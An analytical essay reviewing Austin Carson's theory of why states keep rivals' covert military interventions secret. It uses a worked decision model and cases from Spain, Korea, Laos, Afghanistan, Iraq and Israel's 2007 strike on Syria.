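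This adds a motive that bargaining theories, which treat information as something each government releases or withholds for its own advantage, tend to leave out. On their view, a state that catches its rival lying ought to publish the proof. But in Goffman's terms, rival powers also share an interest in the understood rules within which they compete, and a government that exposes its opponent may lose those rules even if it wins the argument. The sponsor has a related reason to keep up its disguise after the rival has seen through it. If it dropped the disguise, the same pilots flying the same missions would be a new and more provocative act.

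Covert programmes are now exposed more often, however. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones, social media and private investigators among the reasons, and thinks Carson gives this trend too little attention.

### Who knows, and who admits it

While only the rival government knows about an operation, its leader does not have to explain his response in public.

Once the press reports the operation, that leader has to say something. If the sponsor denies everything, the leader can still call the evidence inconclusive or promise an investigation, and citizens who don't want a war can choose to believe the denial. Cormac and Aldrich credit non-acknowledgement with helping to defuse a possible crisis in February 2018, after dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria.

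Once a government publicly acknowledges an attack, the victim's leader can no longer claim to doubt who carried it out, and everyone knows he can't.

By 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. An operation was untraceable if no one would suspect the government's involvement or, at worst, no one could prove it. It was deniable if there was arguable evidence of involvement but ministers could still, as a matter of politics, deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. American directives combined the two. Ronald Reagan's 1981 executive order required that the government's role in covert action be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged, but Reagan later hinted openly that the United States was helping the Afghan rebels.

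Acknowledgement has legal effects too. Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. According to the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, whose argument Winter-Levy summarises, acts that a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of this practice or show how the state interprets its treaties. An unacknowledged raid is therefore a poor precedent for other states. A government that admits using force also has to offer a justification, usually self-defence, which other governments then have to accept or reject. Denying an unlawful attack doesn't make it lawful or relieve the state of responsibility for it.

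Many governments neither confirm nor deny covert operations. Perina, quoted by Cormac and Aldrich, thinks outright denials weaken that policy. If a government denies the operations it did not carry out, people will take its refusal to comment on the others as a partial admission.

A government can also benefit at home from not officially acknowledging what the public already knows. Unnamed American officials gave the press favourable accounts of the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen and mentioned that the Yemeni government had consented. Because Washington had not formally acknowledged any of this, it had technically kept its promise to hide Yemen's role, and watchdog groups struggled to get the US government's casualty estimates and legal reasoning.

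### Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israeli and American intelligence believed it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. President George W. Bush knew about the site because Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked him to bomb it, a request Bush declined. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, knew what he had lost and almost certainly knew who was responsible.

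Israel said nothing about the attack, just as it has never acknowledged its nuclear arsenal. Syria announced that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but said they had done no damage. On 1 October Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building. The next day Israel's military censor let newspapers report that Israel had attacked a military target in Syria, but not what the target was.

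The secrecy spared Assad a public choice between fighting a much stronger military and accepting a visible humiliation. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush recalls suggesting to Olmert that they reveal the operation after a while to isolate Syria. Olmert wanted total secrecy because he didn't want to back Assad into a corner and force him to retaliate. Evidence of motive is rarely this direct, although it comes from a participant writing afterwards.

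The United States published its intelligence in April 2008. Bush said that disclosing it earlier would have made retaliation or a wider confrontation more likely. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel did not acknowledge bombing the reactor until March 2018, when Syria was seven years into a civil war. Israeli ministers then used the acknowledgment to warn Iran.

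The case fits Carson's theory well, but Assad had other reasons for restraint. Syria had not declared the reactor to international inspectors, and a full complaint would have drawn them to the site. He might also have decided not to retaliate because his military was weak, even if Israel had announced the raid at once. Israel did announce its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back.

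We learn more about the law by comparing the 2007 strike with Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Israel claimed self-defence for the 1981 raid, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. The Council passed no resolution on the 2007 strike. Israel had offered no justification for the Council to reject, and Syria denied there had been a reactor.

Cormac and Aldrich treat Israel's strike on Syria's reactor mainly as a message to Iran, and argue that it could deter only if no one believed Israel was innocent. On this reading, Israel wanted Iran to notice its resolve and Syria to notice its restraint. That is possible, but Israel had an obvious reason to destroy the reactor whether or not Iran was watching, and Iran continued enriching uranium afterwards.

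### Why an unbelievable denial might matter

Dan Reiter, a political scientist who reviewed Carson's book in the roundtable, asked why it should matter that everyone pretends not to know something when everyone knows it. He accepted that public denial can help rivals control escalation, but he thought it was one instance of a broader human habit that Carson had not fully explained. He compared it to the way a politician's supporters can overlook a scandal as long as she keeps denying it. Goddard raised a similar point about conventions such as calling soldiers "volunteers". They work because both sides understand them, but the book doesn't explore why they exist.

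Denial may survive discovery partly because it changes what the act means. Bloch and McManus borrow the idea that an act is a challenge only if someone intends it as one. They compare a student who reads a phone in class with one who holds up a newspaper. The professor can ignore the phone because she might plausibly have missed it, but the newspaper challenges her authority. Likewise, a state that denies an attack is not daring its victim to respond.

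Bloch and McManus's experiments give this limited support. In the third, the evidence was so strong that a denial did little to calm people. It still made them less worried about damage to America's reputation and less certain that Iran was responsible, but it had no clear effect on how insulted they felt. They did not test whether a denial reassures the victim that the attacker wants to avoid escalation, because they expect that to work mostly on elites. The evidence for Carson's second mechanism therefore still comes from historical cases.

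Cormac and Aldrich would define covert action by non-acknowledgement, without requiring that denials be plausible. That requirement dates from a 1948 US National Security Council directive, under which the government had to be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for an operation that came to light. They argue that plausible deniability was partly self-delusion from the start. A book describing the CIA's covert programme in Europe appeared in 1953, newspapers reported on the training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and some "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people. They admit that this record omits operations that stayed secret, so it probably overstates how often covert action is exposed. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, add that a state's open actions can make its covert ones harder to attribute, which would make some denials more believable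 than the evidence alone would suggest.

If denials often fail to convince, leaders must get something else from them. Cormac and Aldrich think restraint is only part of it. Open secrets can make a leader look decisive. John F. Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 percent after the Bay of Pigs, which astonished him. Open secrets can also make a state look more powerful than it is, as when Western commentators blamed Moscow for every disturbance in eastern Europe. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, goes further, arguing that covert action exists to serve stories about security threats that matter to the audiences a government depends on for power.

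Michael Poznansky, another scholar of covert action, has emphasised that a denial can protect a leader from personal blame even when no one doubts that his country was responsible, because subordinates can be blamed instead. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, said the agency designed covert operations so that they "did not explode in the President's face". This explanation fits the early Cold War better than later decades, because in the 1970s Congress began requiring presidents to report covert actions through a formal finding, which makes it hard for them to claim ignorance. Poznansky has also argued that states act covertly out of concern for international law, a motive that the finding requirement would not remove.

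These other explanations are a problem for Carson's argument that denial signals restraint. A leader who denies an operation to escape blame, or to avoid admitting a breach of the law, hasn't promised to limit how far he will go, but the rival sees the same denial as it would from a leader signaling restraint.

### How a rival can misread restraint

Some governments use denial to confuse their rivals. Cormac and Aldrich describe Russia's denials in Ukraine in 2014 as a way to blur whether there was a war and who was fighting it, which made it harder for a slow-moving alliance such as NATO to decide on a response. They also think Russia's methods showed Washington that Moscow would avoid direct conflict. Both may be true, but a signal of restraint works only if the rival can tell where the limits are, and ambiguity hides them. Schelling described how a state can take what it wants in small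 steps, each too minor to be worth a fight. A government that has already lost ground this way several times will see another deniable operation as a test of its resolve.

A rival that mistakes restraint for weakness may push harder, believing that the intervener is hiding because it would withdraw if discovered. For the United States in Korea, this would have meant attacking the airfields in Manchuria on the assumption that Stalin would abandon his pilots rather than admit they were there. American intelligence did not make that assumption, but dressing Russian pilots in Chinese uniforms did not rule it out.

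The opposite mistake is to interpret preparation for a surprise attack as restraint. In October 1950 China secretly moved a large army into North Korea, and within weeks those troops were driving the UN forces back. Carson uses this as an example of secrecy for military advantage. An American analyst who had found the troops in October and taken their concealment as a sign of moderation would have been wrong. The Soviet fighter units that went into combat in November were also disguised, but they did combine secrecy with restraint.

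The analyst could have distinguished the Soviet case by the pilots' conduct after the Americans detected them, but not by their disguises. The pilots had no surprise left to protect, and they still kept away from the front for more than two years. A government that has just discovered a hidden force has no such record to go by. O'Rourke asks how an audience can know that a covert act is meant as a signal, and in the first days after a discovery the audience often can't.

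## How a state decides between silence and exposure

A government that has just detected a rival's covert operation must decide whether to expose it before knowing how far the rival means to go. Waiting is attractive at this stage because the government can't take back an exposure, but if it stays quiet it can still publish later, unless someone else does so first. After American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers debated a response, then announced it on television himself. According to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, government control of such pictures helped him do this in the middle of an election campaign.

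### What exposure offers and what it risks

A rival can lose friends when its secret is exposed. Proof that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea would have hurt Moscow at the United Nations, where it presented itself as a peacemaker. American allies who had doubted the need for a greater effort might have sent more troops. At home, a leader can take credit for catching the rival and explain losses that would otherwise look like incompetence. Carson told E-International Relations that exposure can also identify the opponent's weaknesses and speed up countermeasures.

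The main risk of exposure is domestic pressure on both sides to retaliate. In the same interview, Carson added that a state which publicises a breach of well-known limits also suggests to its rival that it doesn't care much about those limits. The rival may then see less reason to respect them.

A leader with no hawks to fear may still prefer silence. According to the Hudson Institute review, a government that complains about an intervention and then does little may only reveal its weakness. If a president has already decided not to bomb the airfields that enemy pilots are using, he gains little by telling the world whose pilots they are. Any credit a leader earns by exposing a rival may not last, because people who hear the accusation will want to know what he is going to do about it.

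### When Carson expects silence

Carson expects a detector to collude under three conditions, one of which is a severe risk of escalation. According to Weeks, in Goddard's roundtable, Carson's two main examples of interventions that carry this risk are those that could involve a clash between great powers and those that widen the area of the war.

Both sides must also want to control the risk. Schuessler argued that if the stakes are high enough, a government may think losing is worse than a large war. In his view, the major powers could accept losing the wars in Carson's book, and they would not behave the same way in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. If he is right, the theory covers fewer conflicts than the danger of escalation alone would suggest, because the disputes most likely to cause a world war are often those in which neither side can accept defeat.

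Finally, silence works only if few others have the information or those who have it are also keeping quiet. A state that detects a rival's secret achieves little by staying silent if an ally or a newspaper is about to publish the same story.

### A worked example

A small model shows how these conditions interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it is not Carson's. (He has worked on a formal model of a related choice. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, compare a state that can either publicise or obscure a violation of international rules with a monitoring body that has no option to obscure it.)

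Let *B* be what the detector gains from exposure, *p* the chance that publicity forces escalation, and *L* the loss if it does. The expected loss from publicity is then *pL*. Let *q* be the chance that others reveal the secret anyway, and *E* the penalty for having hidden it, such as the anger of voters, legislators and allies when they learn what the government knew.

A government that exposes the operation can expect *B* − *pL*. If it stays silent and the secret holds, it gains and loses nothing. If the secret comes out, it faces the same danger of escalation, pays the penalty, and gets no credit for the revelation, so it can expect −(*pL* + *E*). Since this happens with probability *q*, silence is worth −*q*(*pL* + *E*) on average. Silence is better when

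−*q*(*pL* + *E*) > *B* − *pL*

and rearranging gives

(1 − *q*)*pL* > *B* + *qE*.

The left side is the expected harm that silence prevents. It shrinks as *q* rises because silence prevents nothing if the secret gets out anyway. The right side is the gain the government gives up by not publishing, plus the expected penalty for concealment.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* is 100, *B* is 4 and *E* is 5. The condition becomes 10 − 10*q* > 4 + 5*q*, or 6 > 15*q*, so silence is better only while *q* is below 0.4. Even though the expected loss from publicity is two and a half times the gain from exposure, a 40 percent leak risk cancels the case for silence.

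Silence may also bring a lasting benefit if the rival goes on respecting the limits of the war as long as both sides keep the secret. Say this future restraint is worth 5 to the detector. The detector gets it only if the secret holds, so the left side becomes (1 − *q*)(*pL* + 5). The condition is now 15 − 15*q* > 4 + 5*q*, or 11 > 20*q*, and the threshold rises to 0.55. A government that expects a long rivalry can therefore tolerate a greater risk of leaks than one that cares only about the present episode.

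The threshold is sensitive to the other quantities too.

| Change to the first example | Silence is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Chance of escalation doubles to 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Chance of escalation halves to 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gain from exposure doubles to 8 | 0.13 |
| Penalty for hiding falls to 0 | 0.60 |
| Penalty for hiding doubles to 10 | 0.30 |
| Future restraint worth 5 | 0.55 |

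No official can measure the chance of escalation to within a few percentage points. If one adviser put it at 10 percent and another at 5 percent, they would disagree about what to do whenever the risk of a leak was between 10 and 40 percent. The penalty for hiding is nearly as hard to estimate, because Myrick's experiments did not cover silence about an enemy's operations.

The model also assumes that a leak is as dangerous as an official announcement. It may be less dangerous, because a rival can more easily ignore a newspaper story that the government neither confirms nor denies. If a leak is half as dangerous as an announcement, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But a leak could be more dangerous if anger about the cover-up adds to anger about the attack. If it is one and a half times as dangerous, the threshold falls to 0.3.

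### Who else might reveal the secret

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who could cause one. If each of four outsiders has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). A fifth outsider raises it to 41 percent, just past the threshold in the first example. The chance also grows with time. A secret with a 10 percent chance of coming out each year has a 41 percent chance of doing so within five years. Secrecy matters most while the news could still cause escalation. American intelligence had to keep the Soviet pilots secret for a little over two years before the armistice. A leak after that would have been embarrassing but much less dangerous.

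In 1951 few people outside government could have proved who was flying the MiGs. Today private companies sell images that only superpowers could once obtain. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* cites a calculation by Igor Morić of Princeton University that commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours. The satellites with the highest resolution can pick out an object the size of a cutting board.

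*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021) calls a government's choice about whether, when and how to release sensitive information about foreign actors the "disclosure decision", and argues that private groups can now make it instead. After his 2018 summit with Kim Jong-un, President Trump said that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, researchers used commercial images to identify thirteen hidden North Korean missile bases. The paper's survey experiments found that such images can shift public opinion and, depending on what they show, weaken or strengthen the effect of government statements. A state that detects a rival's activity and wants to play it down may therefore find its own public harder to persuade.

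The Good Authority article, by the same two researchers, describes a case in which private analysts probably broke a government's silence. In the summer of 2021, analysts using satellite images found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China, weeks after others had found a separate field. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, then all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. It had probably known about the silos for some time. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos suggest that Washington may have kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources or to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher policy towards Beijing, but they report nothing that settles which it was.

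Strategic Command's response also suggests that the model understates the value of silence in one respect. A detector that lets others publish first can still confirm the story and get some of the diplomatic gain, without revealing how it knew. If it could keep half of *B*, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.4 to 0.46.

Satellites could have counted the MiGs at Antung, but they couldn't have told a Russian pilot from a Chinese one. People on the ground with phones are more useful for showing who is involved. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) gives the example of eastern Ukraine in 2014, where personal photographs posted on social media proved that Russian troops were present. Open-source investigators, who work from public or commercially available material, can go further and identify individuals. One such group, Bellingcat, apparently identified the Russian agents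 who had travelled to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal. Winter-Levy cites newspaper reports that British officials learned of several of Bellingcat's findings not long before the public did, which would have left them almost no time to choose between silence and exposure.

Insiders leak as well. In 2019 Carson expected clashes between President Trump and his bureaucracy to produce more leaks by dissatisfied officials, possibly including information that other countries had shared in confidence. Winter-Levy notes that the risk varies even among democracies, because press laws and journalists' deference to the government differ. The public may also work out part of a secret without any leak. In a model by Joseph and Malis, public statements and actions before a secret policy has succeeded can draw attention to it. A state that had detected a secret could likewise draw attention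 to it by visibly moving its forces in response, even if it said nothing.

Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that better communications make covert missions more likely to come to light, so leaders use them less. If so, other states will less often have to choose between silence and exposure. Carson expects states to adapt, partly by relying more on open secrets. That would make sense if an unconfirmed story is less dangerous than an official accusation.

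Governments can also reduce the risk of exposure. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) describes reports that Planet Labs and other American companies restricted access to images of Iran and its neighbours during the Iran war, in Planet's case at the US government's request. At about the same time, a Chinese company, MizarVision, reportedly published enhanced images of American bases in the Middle East. The US government can pressure companies it licenses, but it may have no such power over foreign ones. The US Kyl-Bingaman Amendment accounts for this by tying its limits on satellite images of Israel to what foreign suppliers already sell.

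### Why other governments stay silent

Carson argues that a state is more likely to collude when other states that know the secret are not exposing it. But those states face the same choice, so their silence also needs explaining. If Britain is quiet because France is, and France because Britain is, we still don't know why either began keeping the secret. Weeks objects that neither Carson's theory nor his case studies explain this.

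In the model, too, fear of escalation cannot by itself explain whether states stay silent or speak. Suppose only two governments have detected the operation, and the numbers in the first example apply to both. If each is confident that the other will say nothing, *q* is near zero and both stay silent. If each thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to speak, both do better to speak first. Both outcomes are consistent with the same fear of escalation.

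A small loss of confidence in each other can tip the governments from silence to exposure. Suppose there is also a 35 percent chance that journalists will find the story. Two governments that trust each other completely would still keep quiet, because 35 percent is below the threshold. If each gives the other a 10 percent chance of talking, the total risk rises above the threshold to 41.5 percent (1 − 0.65 × 0.9), and both should expose the operation. Satellites and phones make journalists more likely to find the story, which also makes governments more sensitive to doubts about one another.

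Carson's reply in the roundtable does not address this objection. He could answer that the other governments stay silent because they also fear a wider war. That would explain the silence of states close to the fighting, but not how they come to trust each other to stay silent. Australian and South African squadrons flew alongside the Americans in Korea, and their governments could have learned about the Soviet pilots. These allies may instead have kept quiet because they depended on Washington, in which case one powerful state's preference would explain several states' silence. Historians would need the allies' own records to tell whether they feared a wider war or were deferring to Washington.

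### Tacit collusion between firms

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines tacit collusion as the ability of a small group of competing firms to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense by coordinating without an explicit agreement. Each firm could take its rivals' customers by charging less, but it refrains because the others would retaliate by cutting their own prices, and future profits would disappear.

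In the standard textbook version, the firms split a profit of 100 a year equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes nearly all of it for one year, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. With two firms, a cheater gains an extra 50 now but loses 50 a year from then on, so collusion holds if each firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. With ten firms, a cheater gains an extra 90 now but loses only 10 a year, so each firm must value next year's profit at least 90 percent as much as this year's. For *n* firms, the figure is 1 − 1/*n*.

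Larger groups also cooperate less in experiments. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier studies with two new experiments, which had 368 participants in total. Tacit collusion fell as the number of firms rose from two to three and again from three to four. Martinez-Martinez and Normann distinguish two reasons why larger groups might cooperate less. Members may no longer benefit from cooperating even if everyone else does, or they may still benefit but find it too risky because one defector is enough to ruin it. Weeks's objection concerns the second reason, since governments that would all gain from silence may still not trust one another to keep it.

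A group of allies may keep a secret better than its size would suggest, because allied governments can discuss it in private. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran experiments with groups of two, four and six firms. Two firms colluded more easily than larger groups when they could not communicate, but the number of firms made no significant difference when they could exchange non-binding written messages. Rivals usually have to keep a secret without such talks, but this may be easier when there are only two of them.

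A state that keeps a rival's secret preserves the rival's future restraint, much as a colluding firm protects its future profits by keeping prices high. Exposing the secret risks ending that restraint, as cutting prices risks a price war. If Washington had exposed the Soviet pilots, Moscow could have retaliated by letting them fly over the front. The rival may also be able to expose some of the other state's secrets. But a firm can raise its prices again next year, while a government can't make the public forget what it has published. Journalists and private analysts are outside the arrangement, like a new competitor with no interest in keeping prices high. They gain from publishing, and neither government can punish them by resuming attacks on the other.

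### How a rival can exploit silence

A rival that expects the detector to keep quiet may intervene more in secret, because intervention is safer when nobody will expose it. In his interview, Carson called this a moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the harm.

A rival can expand an operation further without being exposed when the detector places more value on keeping the peace through silence. In the first example, suppose the chance of a leak is 20 percent. Silence then prevents an expected loss of 8, and the expected penalty for hiding is 1, so the detector will stay quiet unless exposure would gain it more than 7. At present it would gain 4. The rival can therefore expand its operation, making it more damaging and a greater scandal if revealed, until the gain from exposure reaches 7. If the detector also values future restraint at 5, the limit rises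 to 11.

Past silence can make this worse. A government that has hidden an operation for two years cannot expose it without admitting that it knew all along, so it would face the penalty for concealment even if it published the news itself. Its payoff from exposure falls to *B* − *E* − *pL*, which is −11 in the first example, while its payoff from silence is still −15*q*. Silence is then the better choice as long as the risk of a leak is below 73 percent, compared with 40 percent at the start. A government that first kept quiet to avoid a war may stay quiet later partly to protect itself.

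The Soviet effort in Korea grew after the Americans detected it, as one would expect from moral hazard. But the corps commander attributed the increase to his new airfield, and Moscow may have planned the expansion regardless of what Washington said in public.

There are limits to how much a rival can exploit a detector's silence. Reiter noted in the roundtable that the more troops a state sends, the less likely it is to keep them secret. He argued that China could not have achieved its aims in Korea with an intervention small enough to hide, because by October 1950 only a massive one could save North Korea. A rival that wants silence to protect it therefore has to run a smaller operation than it might otherwise choose.

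A state that detects a rival's secret operation can also retaliate covertly, which Carson pointed to as a way to hurt the rival while keeping the secret. American pilots did something like this over the Yalu when they shot down MiGs that Moscow denied were its own. Such losses may deter a rival from expanding its operation if it cares about losing men and aircraft as much as it would about being exposed.

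## What five wars and recent cases show

Carson tested his argument on four wars, Spain (1936–39), Korea (1950–53), Vietnam (1964–68) and Afghanistan (1979–86), and looked briefly at Iraq under American occupation. He divided each war into interventions, which *Secret Wars* defines as combat-related aid from an outside state that includes some role for personnel. For each, he asked how great the risk of a wider war was, whether the sponsor acted openly or covertly, and what rivals did once they detected it.

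Carson can compare interventions within a single war. China and the Soviet Union both fought the Americans over Korea in the winter of 1950, so neither the enemy nor the period can explain why one hid its role far more carefully than the other. He also checks whether states acted as the theory predicts and whether they did so for the reasons it gives. A state may act covertly for reasons unrelated to escalation, so he looks in the records for leaders who chose secrecy or silence because they feared it.

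In Goddard's roundtable, Schuessler says that by the book's own tally, the theory explains 12 of 16 interventions on both counts. He does not name the other four, but he credits Carson with admitting where the evidence is mixed or weak. Judging by the facts of the cases, Italy's intervention in Spain and China's in Korea seem hardest for the theory to explain.

Coin tosses would get 12 or more of the 16 interventions right about 4 percent of the time. But the theory had advantages over a coin, because Carson developed it on Korea and judged how risky each intervention was after learning how it turned out. If he counts the American, Chinese and Soviet interventions in Korea as three successes, the score without them is 9 of 13, which a coin would match or beat about 13 percent of the time. And if most of the 16 were covert, guessing "covert" every time would also have done well.

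Arbitter has a related complaint, that Carson applies the theory under such narrow conditions that it is hard to rebut. In a passage the Hudson Institute review quotes, Carson says the theory is no "master cause" of wartime secrecy and that other motives can operate in the same conflict. That caveat is sensible, but it lets a defender blame any failure on another motive. So the tally of cases matters less than the evidence in the records of what leaders feared.

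### Spain: three interventions in one war

In July 1936 army officers rebelled against the Spanish Republic. Germany and then Italy sent aid to the rebels, while most Soviet aid to the Republic began arriving in October, according to Aspects of History's *The Spanish Civil War*. France and Britain, fearing a European war, proposed that everyone stay out. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union signed the resulting Non-Intervention Agreement. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Non-Intervention Committee* says that Germany and Italy never meant to comply, and that Hitler and his high command thought Germany would not be ready for its next war until 1940.

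Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy hid their roles in Spain to different degrees. The first German airmen travelled there as tourists, and the Condor Legion that followed wore no German insignia. It had about 5,000 men at any one time. The Soviet programme began on Stalin's orders (Roberts 2023, *Stalin, Spain and the Making of a Warlord*) and sent only two or three thousand people over the whole war, many of them under Spanish names. Italy had nearly 50,000 soldiers in Spain by early 1937. It called them volunteers, but the Italian press celebrated their victories as Italy's own.

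Germany fits the theory best. Winter-Levy describes records Carson found of German officials tracking the Soviet intervention and adjusting their own to avoid emboldening hawks in France and Britain. When Franco's side asked for whole German divisions in December 1936, Hitler refused. But he had another reason for holding back. In November 1937 he told his commanders that a complete victory for Franco was undesirable and that Germany would gain from a longer war.

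Italy sent several times as many men as Germany and disguised its involvement much less, though it ran the same risk of a European war. The historian Glyn Stone describes close diplomatic and military collaboration between Italy and Germany in Spain, so the Italian government almost certainly knew what worried the Germans. Mussolini probably cared more about prestige, which a hidden victory would not have given him.

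Of the states that detected secret intervention in Spain, Britain had the most to lose from a wider war. *Appeasement Debased* (2020) describes how the British government pressed other states to stay publicly committed to the non-intervention agreement even after open violations had destroyed its credibility. In the summer of 1937 Italian submarines secretly attacked ships bound for Spanish Republican ports. The British Admiralty was reading Italian naval codes and knew the submarines were Italian. In September Britain and France called a conference at Nyon, in Switzerland, to deal with what they called piracy. They agreed on naval patrols with orders to sink attacking submarines, without naming a culprit. The attacks largely stopped, and Italy later joined the patrols.

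The Soviet Union had openly accused Italy of sinking two Soviet merchant ships. Britain had discovered the same campaign, but it was trying to contain the war and still hoped to draw Mussolini away from Hitler, while the Soviet Union wanted Britain and France to stand up to Mussolini. Carson's condition that both sides must want to control the risk explains their different responses fairly well.

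The three interveners also kept silent only some of the time. In the roundtable, Carson lists Nazi Germany among the governments that colluded, but German propaganda emphasized Bolshevism in Spain, and in autumn 1936 Italian and Soviet delegates accused each other's governments before the committee that supervised the agreement.

The bombing of the German warship *Deutschland* shows the kind of escalation these governments were trying to avoid. In May 1937 aircraft with Soviet crews, flying for the Republic, bombed the ship off Ibiza and killed 31 sailors. No one could hide the attack, and two days later Germany openly retaliated against the Republic by shelling the port of Almería, but left the Soviet Union out of it. The Republic's defence minister wanted to bomb the German fleet in return, even if it started a European war, but Moscow opposed him.

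### Korea: two open interventions and a covert one

The United States entered the Korean War openly in June 1950. Carson expects states to hide interventions that could lead to a clash between great powers or spread the fighting to new areas. But in June the enemy was North Korea, and American officials expected Stalin to stay out. *Covert Wars, To What End?*, Christopher Preble's review in War on the Rocks, quotes the diplomat John Davies, who thought the Kremlin knew it was "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy". An open intervention therefore looked fairly safe, and it had United Nations backing.

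The same review reports that Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, feared that hawkish voices would push the United States into further military operations that went against its interests. A State Department memo advised keeping the freedom to take limited action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war from Congress. These papers are evidence for the theory because they show officials worrying about pressure to expand the war.

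China's intervention in Korea is harder for the theory to explain. China moved its army in secretly in October to gain surprise, then attacked in the open with some 300,000 men. The danger of war between China and the United States was extremely high, so under the theory we would expect a more limited and better hidden operation. Reiter argues that a force small enough to hide could not have saved North Korea, which seems right. Carson replies that even large ground forces can use what he calls "(im)plausible denial". China called its soldiers volunteers and never declared war, which let both governments treat the fighting as less than a war between them.

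The American response to China both challenges and supports the theory. China's intervention was public and killed thousands of Americans, yet the war stayed in Korea, so secrecy was not essential to limiting it. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, publicly pressed for attacks on China itself. President Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951, and American aircraft still did not bomb the Manchurian airfields.

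But Truman's restraint hurt him badly at home. Crowds turned out to cheer MacArthur, and the Senate held hearings on his dismissal. Policymakers had received the first good evidence of the Soviet pilots on 30 March, less than two weeks before the dismissal. If that evidence had become public, Truman, already under attack for being soft on China, would also have had to explain why he was letting Soviet airmen shoot down Americans.

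### Laos: a secret that survived the newspapers

In 1962 an international agreement at Geneva reaffirmed the neutrality of Laos and required foreign troops to leave. North Vietnam kept thousands of soldiers there, many guarding its supply route to South Vietnam, but denied it. The United States kept up a covert war against them that, according to *Laos at War* (2025), ended with a peace agreement in 1973.

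In 1961, the CIA had begun arming the Hmong, an ethnic minority in the highlands. According to Washington Monthly's *From Spying to Killing* (2017), the agency eventually built an army of tens of thousands of fighters from the hill tribes. A limited American bombing campaign supported it from 1964.

Moscow knew about the American role and had more or less agreed to overlook it. Country Studies' *The Secret War* describes an understanding with Georgi Pushkin, the Soviet negotiator, that the Soviet Union would not feel compelled to respond on behalf of its ally in Hanoi as long as the United States did not technically violate the Geneva agreement. An open American campaign would have forced Moscow to choose between helping Hanoi and being seen not to help. Colluding rivals usually have to guess what the other side will tolerate, so a spoken understanding like this is unusually good evidence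 of collusion.

China may have had a similar preference. When the Laotian prime minister visited Beijing in April 1964, Premier Zhou Enlai advised him to keep the questions of Laos and Vietnam separate.

Reporters wrote about American involvement in Laos during the 1960s, but officials still refused to acknowledge it. Carson cited President Johnson's covert moves as an example of an open secret in a talk covered by The Chicago Maroon (*What is the point of keeping a secret if everyone knows*). But *Reporting Laos* (Dickey, 2001) argues that policymakers kept the main details secret until late 1969 without a serious challenge from the mainstream American media. President Nixon acknowledged American air operations in March 1970. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained at the time that his statement justified the growth of the air war without admitting that it had grown.

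Fear of escalation explains the early secrecy better than the later secrecy. According to *Washington Monthly*, the bombing rose from 20 sorties a day in January 1968 to about 300 by the end of 1969. American opinion was turning against the war in Vietnam during this increase, and the *New York Review* critic noted that television crews could not reach the bombing. By then the White House had at least as much reason to fear doves as hawks. Carson's chapter on Vietnam stops in 1968, so it leaves out most of this period.

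The war in Laos was also limited only for the outside powers. Dickey puts the toll at up to 200,000 Laotian civilians killed and about 500 Americans killed or missing.

### Afghanistan and Iraq

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington hid its aid to the rebels because it feared that Moscow would attack Pakistan, through which the weapons passed. At first the CIA mostly supplied Soviet-designed weapons, which the rebels could plausibly have captured. In March 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that authorised more sophisticated arms and made Soviet withdrawal the aim. From 1986 the rebels were firing American Stinger missiles, which they obviously had not captured. Preble notes that the administration still concealed some of its activities to prevent further escalation.

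The theory would explain why American officials made less effort to hide their aid if they had come to think a Soviet attack on Pakistan less likely. It fits Soviet behaviour less well, because the Soviet press denounced American support for the rebels from early 1980, partly to justify the invasion. The Kremlin controlled the press, so it could make the accusation without much risk that its own public would demand an attack on Pakistan.

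Iran covertly supplied weapons to Shiite militias fighting the American occupation of Iraq. Washington kept quiet about this for a time, as Carson told E-International Relations, and then went public in 2007. Preble points out that no groundswell for escalation followed. If exposure strengthens hawks, Americans should have called for retaliation against a country that was helping to kill their soldiers. Preble concludes that elites are often more hawkish than the public.

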